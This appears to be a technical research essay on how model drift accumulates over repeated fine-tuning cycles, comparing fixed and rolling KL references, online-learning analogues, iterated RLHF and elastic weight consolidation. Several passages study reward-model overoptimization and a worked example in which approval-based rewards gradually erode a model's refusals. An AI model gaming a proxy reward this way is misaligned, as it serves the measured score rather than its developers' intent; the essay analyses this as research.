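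Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, prove the corresponding result for regression with many weights. They show that a cycle with either a rolling squared-distance penalty or a limited number of gradient steps is equivalent to one gradient step on a modified task loss. The modified loss differs between the two methods, so they don't match exactly in every direction at once. In a direction with h = 10, the ten steps above multiply the distance by 0.35, while the penalty of 9.5 multiplies it by 0.49. A limit on steps therefore restrains steep directions less than the equivalent penalty does.

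The comparison also makes the ratchet less surprising. Fifty cycles of ten steps on the same task are one training run of 500 steps, with the model saved every ten. After 500 steps, the weight in the example is at 0.993. Saving the model frequently doesn't limit where a run ends up, and a rolling penalty similarly does little to limit the total drift.

If a model has more weights than a task needs, the previous checkpoint still acts partly as an anchor, even when the model is trained to convergence on each task. Many settings of the weights solve such a task, and in linear regression, gradient descent finds the one closest to its starting point. The previous checkpoint therefore determines whatever the current task leaves unconstrained. For example, if a task only requires that two weights sum to 1, a model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (2, 0) ends at (1.5,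 −0.5).

### Mirror descent and follow-the-regularized-leader

Online learning, the theory of making decisions against a stream of losses, has a similar contrast between two families of algorithms. In every round the algorithm picks weights and then receives a loss. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight. McMahan (2014), in *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning*, analyses both families. In their simplest versions, with gₜ for the slope of the loss in round t, mirror descent picks the weights that minimize

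gₜ·θ + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₜ₋₁‖²

and follow-the-regularized-leader picks those that minimize

(g₁ + … + gₜ)·θ + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Mirror descent is centred on the last iterate, much as a rolling anchor is. If it uses the full loss instead of the loss's slope, it is identical to a cycle with a rolling anchor. McMahan calls this variant an implicit update. The rival method is centred on the origin, but it is not equivalent to using a fixed anchor.

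McMahan explains that, with a constant λ and no limits on the weights, mirror descent and follow-the-regularized-leader both set the weights in every round to θ₀ minus 1/λ times the sum of all gradients so far. Under a constant gradient g, both therefore drift by Tg/λ over T rounds, even though follow-the-regularized-leader always penalizes distance from θ₀. Its summed loss grows with every round, while the strength of its penalty stays the same. A fixed anchor limits drift in fine-tuning because each cycle balances the penalty against only that cycle's loss.

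Using full losses instead of slopes doesn't restore the limit. In the one-weight example, follow-the-regularized-leader gives θₜ = t/(t + 9), which is 0.1 after one cycle, 0.53 after ten and 0.85 after fifty. This resembles a fixed anchor combined with replay of all earlier data, where the data's total influence grows with each cycle. To hold the weight at 0.1, λ would have to grow in proportion to t. Dual averaging, a common version of the algorithm, strengthens the penalty only in proportion to √t, so the weight would still reach 0.44 after fifty cycles.

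Once λ changes over time, the two families behave differently and the choice of centre matters. *Scale-Free Online Learning* (2016) gives examples in which mirror descent with an adaptive penalty has regret that grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds. One of them, according to *Isotuning With Applications To Scale-Free Online Learning* (2021), uses the squared-distance penalty of this section. In *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging*, Fang, Harvey and colleagues (2020) explain that the starting point is the only one known to be reasonably close to every candidate solution. If the weights move far from it, later losses can favour a point on the other side, which mirror descent needs many rounds to reach. They fix this by mixing a small fraction of the starting point into every iterate. A developer could do the same with checkpoints. In the constant-gradient case, mixing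 in 5% of the original weights after each cycle would limit the drift to 19g/λ, however long the sequence.

*Parameter-free Mirror Descent* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2022) instead adds a pull towards the starting point, θ₀. For squared distances, if the penalty strength rises from λₜ to λₜ₊₁, the correction is ½(λₜ₊₁ − λₜ)‖θ − θ₀‖². The existing penalty still pulls towards the last iterate, and the increase pulls towards θ₀. When λ is constant, the correction is zero, so it would not reduce the ratchet in the basic example.

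None of these results is directly about drift or forgetting. Evron and colleagues point out that regret in their setting measures each model on the next task, while forgetting measures the latest model on earlier tasks. An algorithm can have low regret and still lose old abilities if later tasks don't require them.

In the online setting, follow-the-regularized-leader can also do badly because it keeps the sum of all past slopes. Jacobsen and Cutkosky restrict a single weight to the range from −1 to 1 and use a loss with slope +1 in the first half of the rounds and −1 in the second. The best weight is −1 at first and 1 afterwards. The sum of the slopes never becomes negative, so follow-the-regularized-leader never picks a positive weight. With 100 rounds and steps of 0.1, it stays at −1 until round 90 and returns to 0 only at the end. Mirror descent stores only its current position, so it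 reaches 0 by round 60 and 1 by round 70. If the developer wants the target to change, discarding the starting point lets the model follow it. A developer using a KL penalty faces the same choice when deciding whether to replace the reference model after each cycle.

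## Replacing the reference model in KL-penalized training

When training maximizes a reward minus a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the optimal model for each cycle. The formula is easy to apply over many cycles, so it can be used to compare keeping the reference model fixed with replacing it after every cycle. In this section, drift means divergence between output distributions.

### The optimum of one cycle

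Suppose output x earns a reward r(x), and training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref:

E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Multiply each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r(x)/β), then divide by a constant Z so that they sum to 1 again. Call the result π*:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Writing π_ref in terms of π* turns the objective into

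β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. If one output's reward is 1 higher than another's, a cycle at β = 2 multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^0.5, or about 1.65, whatever the ratio was before.

### Rewards add up over the cycles

If the developer replaces the reference after every cycle, cycle t ends at πₜ ∝ πₜ₋₁ exp(rₜ/β), where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The same formula applies to πₜ₋₁, and to every model before it, so

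π_T ∝ π₀ exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/β)

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) derives this for models that take images as well as text, with a different reward in each stage of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the reward stays the same. After T cycles, the exponent is then Tr/β, the same as for the optimum of a single cycle with a penalty of strength β/T. Fifty cycles at β = 2 therefore lead to the same optimum as one cycle at β = 0.04.

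In this example, the original model shows a behaviour 1% of the time, the behaviour's reward is 1 higher than the alternative's in every cycle, and β = 2. The KL columns are for the model with the replaced reference.

| Cycle | Share with replaced reference | Share with fixed reference | KL from last checkpoint | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.0017 nats | 0.0017 nats |
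| 5 | 11% | 1.6% | 0.011 nats | 0.17 nats |
| 10 | 60% | 1.6% | 0.031 nats | 2.1 nats |
| 20 | 99.6% | 1.6% | 0.0007 nats | 4.6 nats |

With a fixed reference, raising the share of outputs that show the behaviour to 60% would add 0.59 to the average reward but incur a penalty of 4.2, so the optimum stays at 1.6%. If the reference is replaced after each round, ten rounds reach 60% with a combined penalty of only 0.30. The distance from the last checkpoint is again a poor warning, since it peaks when about half the outputs show the behaviour and then shrinks.

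The chain resembles the constant-gradient case of the weight-space recursion, because a reward pushes in the same direction however far the model has moved. The effect of a faulty reward therefore persists. If a faulty reward in one cycle raises the behaviour from 1% to 1.6%, later cycles with a neutral reward leave it at 1.6%, and only a reward that opposes the behaviour lowers it.

A fixed reference also keeps useful learning from accumulating, which is the main argument for replacing it. With a fixed reference, the optimum of cycle t is proportional to π₀ exp(rₜ/β), which includes no reward except the latest. Whatever the model learned in cycle 3 is lost at the optimum of cycle 4 unless cycle 4 rewards it again.

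The formula assumes that every cycle reaches its exact optimum and that the model can change its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to others. Neither assumption holds for a language model. The formula predicts no change on prompts not used in training, but in practice the answers to those prompts change too, because all prompts share the same weights.

### Resets in long training runs

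Many developers who train language models on human preferences keep the reference model fixed. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) contrasts this with the original form of PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), in which the reference is typically the model from the previous iteration. Some developers have gone back to replacing the reference during long training runs on reasoning problems.

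One of the methods is ProRL (Liu et al., 2025). According to Ackermann and colleagues, it sets the reference to the current model whenever the reward stagnates, because after enough steps the KL penalty overwhelms the reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate report from NVIDIA, describes a similar procedure. NVIDIA trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, over eight successive runs and some 16,000 GPU hours. When validation scores fell or levelled off, the developers replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients.

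Near the end of the first run, training became unstable and scores fell. After a reset, the second run used the same setup and scores rose again. By the end, the model had improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the new reference. Each reset also restarted the optimizer, and the developers changed the data, the reward or the number of samples per problem between later runs. The KL coefficient was also very small, at β = 0.0001. A divergence of 100 nats would add a penalty of only 0.01, so it's a little surprising that the old reference constrained the model at all.

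*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same technique for a different reason. It rewards a model for shorter reasoning, but a model trained this way can learn to stop early and forget how to reason if it changes too fast. To prevent this, the paper adds a KL penalty towards a reference that is reset to the current model at regular intervals. The penalty guards against a single large drift but still allows a long series of small ones, and the paper considers it an advantage that the reference follows the model's progress.

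### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If T cycles with a replaced reference are equivalent to one cycle at β/T, a developer could keep the original reference and lower β instead. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on small models trained to summarize Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of summaries, and a smaller proxy reward model learned to predict those labels. Training used only the proxy's scores, so the gold model could be used to check whether a higher proxy score meant a better summary.

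They reset the reference every 200 steps and tuned β separately for each method. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they searched values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The table gives win rates against reference answers. The gold model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1-nano judged the answers on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
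|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets helped a lot on three of the four summarization models and made little difference on AlpacaFarm, except for the 3B model, where they did worse. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole AlpacaFarm pipeline twice more for the 1.5B model, resets did worse in one repeat (22.3% against 25.1%) and better in the other (42.4% against 38.5%). The AlpacaFarm runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps, long enough for only a few resets, so they provide little evidence about long sequences of resets.

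One test on the summarization task compared a fixed reference model at a lower β (0.06) with resets at β = 0.3. The two should reach the same proxy reward after five resets, and they were close at step 1,200. But the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

A second test kept the original reference and lowered the penalty coefficient to β/i in the i-th stretch of 200 steps, matching the reset schedule. If every stretch reached its optimum, this would produce exactly the same models as resetting the reference. In the test, it worked better than a constant β but worse than resetting.

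Two runs that reached the same optimum would produce the same model, with the same gold score. So at least one method must have stopped short of the optimum, and its path through training affected the result. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets keep the model near the good region it found in the previous stretch of training, while a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model does not.

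Their measurements on Pythia 1B suggest a second reason. After each reset, the gradient spiked and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the proxy's error on the model's own outputs. The next stretch of training therefore began where the proxy was more accurate. They support this with a proof that flat optima go with accurate rewards, but the proof assumes continuous Gaussian actions and text is discrete, so I would give the measurements more weight.

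The chained formula seems to predict fairly well how much proxy reward a sequence of cycles will gain, but it is less reliable for predicting what the final model will be like.

### Moving references in preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without using a reward model. It raises the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, relative to the same ratio under the reference model. The gradient shrinks as the trained model's ratio rises above the reference's.

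Li and colleagues argue that this fading blocks later learning. They train in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. On a hard pair, the original model may give the preferred response almost no probability. The model then has to move so far ahead of the reference that the gradient nearly vanishes. With their β of 0.1, a lead of 50 nats in the log-ratio cuts the gradient to about 1/75 of its initial size. They therefore use each stage's result as the reference for the next, which resets the lead to zero. With this and several other changes to the training data and the loss, they cut hallucinations about images by up to 62.9%.

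Li and colleagues' diagnosis is sound, but the fading gradient is also how DPO keeps the model near its reference, so restoring the gradient removes the limit on how far the model can move. They say that replacing the reference model prevents KL from accumulating across stages. That is true only of the KL penalty, since their formula for the sum of rewards implies that divergence from the original model can keep growing.

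*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) updates the reference within a single training run. A hard update copies the current model into the reference at intervals, such as every few hundred steps. A soft update mixes a fraction α of the current weights into the reference at every step. On Pythia 2.8B, the soft version did best with α between 0.5 and 0.6. At α = 0.6, the original weights make up only about 0.01% of the reference after ten steps, so the soft version is hardly more conservative than the hard one.

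Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference model because DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which moves probability to responses outside the training data. In a toy problem, updating the reference reduced this shift. On summarization with Pythia 6.9B, it improved win rates by 8.4% for DPO and by 14.3% and 15% for two related methods. With Llama 3, the gains on a general benchmark were 9.5, 15.1 and 2.3 points. The researchers say that they are relaxing the constraint that keeps the model close to its starting point, and that moving away from that point is not bad in itself if the metrics improve.

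The gains did not extend to Ackermann and colleagues' summarization task, where DPO with an updated reference scored within two points of ordinary DPO on all four models, higher on two and lower on two. The researchers speculate that resets help mainly by keeping a reward model accurate, and DPO doesn't use a reward model.

*sDPO* (2024) also applies DPO in steps, using progressively more aligned models as references. In a preliminary experiment on 7B-parameter models, an already aligned 7B reference gave better results than either the unaligned starting model or a much larger 70B model. A reference's usefulness evidently did not come from being close to the original model, at least on these benchmarks.

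### Iterated RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses with high predicted reward. Iterated RLHF repeats all three steps, with new comparisons of the latest model's outputs each round. It resembles a sequence of cycles more closely than resetting the reference model within one run does, because both the data and the reward change between rounds.

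Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on a model with 410 million parameters. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the comparisons, and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters learned from them. They tried three starting points for each round:

- the original supervised fine-tuned model, every time;
- the model from the end of the previous round;
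- a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights, with a KL penalty towards that average.

Starting each round from the original language model was the most robust approach. The reward model still improved from round to round, particularly when it trained on the comparisons from all earlier rounds, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed. Learning could therefore carry over through the data even though the language model was reset. Gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization (a rising proxy reward with a falling gold reward) remained after four.

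With the other two starting points, each round began at a larger KL from the original model than the last, and by the fourth round that KL was large. Continuing from the latest model did worst. It overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its mean gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that handled the comparison data the same way but restarted from the original model improved in every round.

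In principle, better reward models could have undone the damage, since a later reward that opposes a bad behaviour subtracts from the sum of rewards. Wolf and colleagues attributed the failure to falling entropy, meaning that after prolonged training the model produced too narrow a range of outputs. A reward can only reinforce an output that the model still samples. Averaging weights worked better and improved results steadily on average, but it could not recover the runs that had overoptimized most severely. It benefited considerably from the larger reward model.

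The starting point probably affected these results more than the reference did. First-round models collapsed at a divergence of around 200 nats, where the KL penalty was only 0.02 because its strength was set to 0.0001. A stronger penalty towards the latest model might have prevented the early damage, leaving less to recover from. The experiment is still useful evidence that damage can persist across rounds when each round builds on the last, even while the reward improves.

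### Learning and the link to the original model

Replacing the reference is most justified when the original model is weak at the task and the reward is reliable. Divergence from a model that fails at the task partly reflects learning. NVIDIA's model, for example, learned to solve logic puzzles that its starting model mostly could not, and its rewards came from programs that checked the answers.

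The main argument against replacing the reference is that side effects the reward doesn't account for can accumulate. Suppose a model refuses 90% of a certain kind of borderline request, and a reward based on user approval is 0.1 lower for a refusal than for an answer. At β = 2, one cycle lowers the refusal rate to 89.5%. A test on 1,000 prompts would probably miss this change, because its standard error is about one percentage point. After fifty cycles, the rate is still 89.5% if the reference is fixed, but 42% if it is replaced each cycle.

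None of the experiments above tests this example directly. *Scaling Up RL* reports accuracy on reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks. Ackermann and colleagues measured win rates, gold rewards and accuracy in mathematics, and Wolf and colleagues measured gold rewards, proxy rewards and KL. Neither group tested whether the model kept its refusals or any other values that the reward did not cover.

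Gorbatovski and colleagues came closest. They had GPT-4 score answers to 150 provocative prompts for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness and other qualities, and found that models trained with an updated reference scored higher than ordinary ones at the same divergence from the starting model. They also tested resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The results are encouraging for a single run on preference data where people judged harmlessness among other things. In a long sequence of cycles that reward only coding or user approval, the reward would include nothing to push the model back towards refusing.

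## Keeping one reference for the whole sequence

With a fixed reference, drift can settle where the penalty's pull towards the original model balances the push from the new data. But a penalty weak enough to permit useful learning may also permit a lot of harmful drift.

### Where the push and the pull balance

Suppose the developer trains cycle t until the penalized loss is flat. The slopes of the task loss and the penalty then cancel:

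∇Lₜ(θₜ) + λ(θₜ − θ₀) = 0, so ‖θₜ − θ₀‖ = ‖∇Lₜ(θₜ)‖/λ

If the length of the task gradient never exceeds G, the weights never drift more than G/λ from θ₀, however many cycles are run. The one-weight comparison of fixed and rolling anchors was a special case of this. The bound holds even if training doesn't converge, provided γλ is at most 1, where γ is the step size. Each gradient step multiplies the displacement from θ₀ by 1 − γλ and adds at most γG, so a model within G/λ of θ₀ stays within that distance.

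Without such a G, drift is not guaranteed to stay bounded. The gradient of a squared loss grows with the distance to the optimum, and with a fixed anchor, h = 1 and λ = 9, the weight moves a tenth of the way from the anchor to the optimum. If steady changes in the data move the optimum to 1, then 2, then 3 units from the anchor, the drift after T cycles is T/10.

A similar limit applies to outputs. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R. The original model has no penalty and a reward of at least 0, so the optimum of any cycle has a penalty of at most R, and its divergence from the original is at most R/β. For the exact optimum, Hoeffding's lemma gives a limit of R²/(8β²), which is tighter when β is above R/8. At R = 1 and β = 2, this limits the average divergence over the training prompts to about 0.03 nats, however many cycles there are.

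Unlike a spring, a KL penalty can pull less strongly as the model moves farther from the original, which these limits don't show. In the one-weight yes/no model, the slope of KL(new ‖ original) is F(θ)(θ − θ₀), and F shrinks as the model becomes more certain. With θ₀ = 0, the pull peaks at 0.22β near θ = 1.5, then falls to 0.05β at 4.6 and 0.0005β at 10. The push from a reward for "yes" shrinks by the same factor F, so it still balances the penalty at the same point. But if another source, such as training on other prompts that share the weight, adds a constant push above 0.22β, the penalty can't balance it and the weight keeps moving away indefinitely.

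### Strong penalties block learning

The original model shows the behaviour discussed earlier 1% of the time, and that behaviour earns a reward 1 higher than the alternative. At β = 2, the optimal model shows it 1.6% of the time. To raise this to 95%, the developer has to lower β to 0.13, which raises the limit on drift from 0.03 nats to about 7. The refusal rate in the earlier example would then fall from 90% to 81% in the first cycle and stay there afterwards.

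Tasks that build on one another make this worse. Suppose each task requires one more unit of movement in the same direction. At the start of cycle t the model is already t − 1 units from the original, so the penalty pulls it back with a force of λ(t − 1). With G = 1 and λ = 0.1, the model can't go beyond ten units, and the eleventh task is blocked. (A pull towards the initial weights can also help later learning, by preserving plasticity in some long sequences.)

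A weak penalty can act too late to stop training from nearly eliminating the best responses. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a constructed example in which the original model gives a best response to a single prompt at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training raises the average reward, but at first the probability of a best response falls until it is exponentially small, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. This happens because each response's update is proportional to its current probability, so a common response with a fairly good reward can gain probability faster than a rarer one with the best reward. Finishing within ε of the best reward requires a β about as small as ε, and a penalty that weak has a noticeable effect only after the best response has almost disappeared. The example is a worst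 case, and although Huang and colleagues expect the same problem in practice, the theorem doesn't establish how common it is.

### Stale references

A reference becomes stale when later cycles need to teach the model responses that the reference almost never produces. Li and colleagues replace the reference between stages because the DPO gradient fades as the model raises the probability of a preferred response above the low probability the reference gives it. They note in their appendix that the gradient has its normal strength at the start of training, when the model equals the reference, however rare the preferred response is. If the reference instead almost never produces the rejected response, the gradient doesn't vanish.

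How much this matters depends on how rare the response is. If the reference favours the rejected response by a factor of a million, the model's log-ratio is 13.8 nats higher than the reference's once the model assigns both responses equal probability. At β = 0.1, the gradient is then still 40% of its initial size. The factor can be far larger for long responses, and the gradient can then nearly disappear.

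The appendix also argues that the KL divergence can become arbitrarily large, which would make optimization effectively intractable. That seems too strong, since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of how rare the response was under the reference. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 50% requires a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, and raising it from one in 10²⁰ requires 22. The developer can still reach 50% in either case by lowering β, but that also loosens the limit on all other changes.

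Li and colleagues found a modest benefit from updating the reference over three stages of increasing difficulty. On one benchmark, 9.67% of responses contained hallucinated objects with a fixed reference and 7.00% with an updated one, a difference of about eight responses in 300. On a second benchmark, updating lowered the hallucination rate from 37.5% to 32.3%, but the average quality score was slightly higher with the fixed reference (3.22 against 3.16). When the data wasn't sorted by difficulty, updating made no difference to the hallucination rate on the first benchmark.

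Huang and colleagues give a more general argument for resets. After T exact rounds, the shortfall from the best reward is at most (β log C)/T, where C is the average number of samples the original model needs to produce a best response. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds the same 1/T improvement when comparing the result with the best of K samples from the original model.

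Huang and colleagues prove that, even with the resets, every checkpoint gives a best response at least half as often as the original model did on most prompts. For 50 rounds, this holds for at least 77% of prompts. The theorem requires each round to end very close to its exact optimum, within about 0.0000002 nats if C is 6. It also covers only the responses with the highest reward, so the model can still drift without limit in ways the reward doesn't measure.

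### Six rounds with a frozen reference

Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) measured what happens in practice in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*. They used LoRA to train a 3-billion-parameter coding model on 311 short Python problems. Each round began with reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing their unit tests. This stage penalized KL divergence from the frozen original model (β = 0.03) but did not cap it. Supervised fine-tuning then reused the programs that passed to teach the model to repair failing code and to choose the better of two solutions. A comparison run used only reinforcement learning, with β = 0.02.

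| | KL from original | Pass rate in training | HumanEval (unseen problems), one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | – | 79.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only, round 5 | 0.0024 | 67.2% | 79.6% |
| Both phases, round 1 | 0.0003 | 59.3% | 79.9% |
| Both phases, round 5 | 0.0822 | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| Both phases, round 6 | 0.0957 | 69.6% | 77.4% |

The penalty was very weak. At the end it was 0.03 × 0.0957, or about 0.003, while the average training reward had risen by 0.10 since the first round. The supervised fine-tuning loss also had no KL term, so that phase could move the model away from the original without penalty until the next round of reinforcement learning. The divergence grew by about 0.02 per round up to the fifth and by 0.0135 in the sixth. It may have been leveling off, but six rounds are too few to tell.

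The evidence of harm is weak. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the final loss of 2.2 percentage points is about four problems, and there was only one run of each kind. The change in the model's style was clearer, as the average length of the programs used in training fell from 185 tokens to 86. Batjargal and Tomuro think the short answers in the supervised data caused this, though the two-phase run also took more training steps.

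### One moving reference and one fixed

A developer can also penalize distance from the last checkpoint and from the original at the same time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, do this for an image generator. In a simplified form, with β_m for the moving reference and β_f for the fixed one, each cycle maximizes

E[rₜ] − β_m KL(π ‖ πₜ₋₁) − β_f KL(π ‖ π₀)

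The optimum satisfies, up to a constant,

log(πₜ/π₀) = a log(πₜ₋₁/π₀) + rₜ/(β_m + β_f), with a = β_m/(β_m + β_f)

Each cycle keeps a fraction a of the accumulated change and adds the new reward. If the reward stays the same, the log-ratio approaches r/β_f, which is the optimum with the fixed reference alone. The drift after any number of cycles is therefore at most R²/(8β_f²) nats, and β_m only affects how quickly the model approaches that optimum.

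For the behaviour that starts at 1%, the shares are as follows:

| Cycle | Moving reference only (β = 2) | Both (β_m = 2, β_f = 0.2) | Fixed reference only (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 60% | 18% | 60% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 42% | 60% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 59% | 60% |

With both references, a single bad cycle does little damage, and repeated bad cycles can't push the share above 60%. The effect of a faulty reward halves about every seven cycles once the reward is neutral again. Useful learning fades at the same rate unless later cycles keep rewarding it.

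In the method Zhu and colleagues actually use, the moving reference is a running average of the model's weights, and the fixed one is the pretrained model with classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. They also multiply the fixed penalty by each image's reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, so the penalty has almost no effect on images with very low rewards. Because of these differences, the limit above doesn't apply exactly, and they say that stability guarantees for their method remain open.

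They tested the method by rewarding legible text in images. Text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%, and a predicted human preference score on other prompts stayed at 0.87. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference, reached 97% accuracy, but its preference score fell to −0.81. The methods differ in more than their references, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to the fixed reference. When Zhu and colleagues made their moving reference follow the model faster, the divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable, and the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds. In their main text-rendering run, each update after step 150 replaced only 0.1% of the moving reference, so it was also nearly fixed for most of the 720 steps.

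### Returning part of the way to the original

Some methods periodically move the weights back toward the original model. Elastic Reset, from *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023), keeps a running average of the weights during training. At each reset, the averaged weights replace the current ones, and the average restarts from the original weights.

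If each stretch between resets moves the model by at most d, and the original weights still make up a fraction w of the average when the stretch ends, the model never gets farther than d/w from the original, however many resets there are. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, w is 0.37 after 100 steps and the limit is 2.7d. After 1,000 steps, w is 0.00004, so the limit is about 23,000d and offers no real protection. The resets therefore have to happen before the original weights' share of the average becomes too small.

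*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) combines three kinds of averaging. Each run uses a running average of its own weights as the KL reference. The method then merges several runs and moves the merged weights part of the way back to that iteration's starting point. The next iteration starts from the result. If each iteration moves the weights by d and the method keeps half of the change, the starting point moves by d/2 per iteration and is 5d from the original weights after ten. Moving halfway back to the original weights instead would keep the starting point within d of them.

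WARP does interpolate between the original weights and the final merged ones at the very end. This shrinks the accumulated distance by a chosen factor but doesn't limit how that distance grows as T increases. Wolf and colleagues' experiment with averaged weights is consistent with this growth, since each round began further from the original model in KL than the one before.

These limits all apply to the distance between models' weights. A model whose weights are halfway between those of two others may not behave halfway between them, so the developer still has to test it.

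### When to refresh the reference

Verma (2026) bases the advice in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* on training runs that used one or a few GPUs. He describes a failure he calls reference drift, in which the reward rises steadily while the KL from the frozen reference climbs without bound and scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. He recommends a β of at least 0.001, ten times the value in NVIDIA's long training runs and in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

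Verma considers it safe to refresh the reference about every 100 steps only if the algorithm is designed for a moving reference. If the reference is meant to preserve the original model's abilities, he prefers to keep it fixed and either raise β or stop earlier. He omits this condition when he recommends refreshing in the summary at the end of his chapter, so a reader who follows only the summary could make drift worse. Twenty refreshes at β = 0.001 have the same optimum as a single penalty of 0.00005 towards the original model, by the formula for accumulated rewards.

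Verma also warns that a β that seems large enough may restrain the model very little, because a common estimator of KL has the right average value but gives a biased gradient when it is part of the loss. Citing other studies, he recommends subtracting the KL penalty from the reward instead. Batjargal and Tomuro added a non-negative KL estimate to the loss, so a biased gradient may be one reason their penalty did so little.

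Refreshing the reference also resets the logged KL that Verma relies on as a warning sign, so the developer has to log the divergence from the original model separately.

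## How elastic weight consolidation accumulates its penalty

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) can center its accumulated penalty on the newest checkpoint, as a rolling anchor does, but the penalty gets stiffer with every task. If the losses are exactly quadratic, EWC gives the same result as training on all the tasks at once, without storing any old data.

### Why the precisions add up

EWC's two-task objective uses the posterior after the first task (the probability distribution over weights given that task's data) as the prior for the second. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, carries the same argument through a sequence of any length. With Dₜ for the data of task t and Lₜ for their negative log-likelihood, Bayes' rule gives

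−log p(θ | D₁, …, Dₜ) = Lₜ(θ) − log p(θ | D₁, …, Dₜ₋₁) + constant

Suppose a Gaussian centred at θₜ₋₁ with precision matrix Pₜ₋₁ approximates the previous posterior. Training on task t then minimizes

Lₜ(θ) + ½(θ − θₜ₋₁)ᵀPₜ₋₁(θ − θₜ₋₁)

and ends at θₜ. The slope of this sum is zero at θₜ, so near that point the sum is approximately a quadratic centred there. Its curvature is Pₜ₋₁ from the penalty plus the curvature of Lₜ. If the model predicts task t almost perfectly, the curvature of Lₜ is about NₜFₜ, the number of examples times the Fisher information per example. The new precision is therefore Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + NₜFₜ, and over the whole sequence

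P_T = N₁F₁ + N₂F₂ + … + N_TF_T

plus the precision of any prior on the weights before the first task. EWC leaves out that prior and keeps only the diagonal of each F. It also replaces Nₜ with an adjustable strength λₜ, because with finite data the Gaussian tends to be too narrow. The penalty for the next task is then

½ Σᵢ (λ₁F₁,ᵢ + … + λₜFₜ,ᵢ)(θᵢ − θₜ,ᵢ)²

which requires two stored numbers per weight, however many tasks there have been.

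### The ideal case is a running mean

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and learns two tasks, each with a quadratic loss of curvature 1. Task A's optimum is at 0 and task B's is at 1. Training on A brings the weight to 0. Training on B with A's penalty then minimizes ½(θ − 1)² + ½θ², which moves the weight to 0.5. The penalty for a third task is centred at 0.5 and has stiffness 2. It differs from the sum of the two task losses only by a constant, so the approximation introduces no error in this case.

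The same holds after any number of tasks. With optima c₁, c₂, … and equal curvature, the penalty before task t has stiffness t − 1, and

θₜ = ((t − 1)θₜ₋₁ + cₜ)/t = θₜ₋₁ + (cₜ − θₜ₋₁)/t

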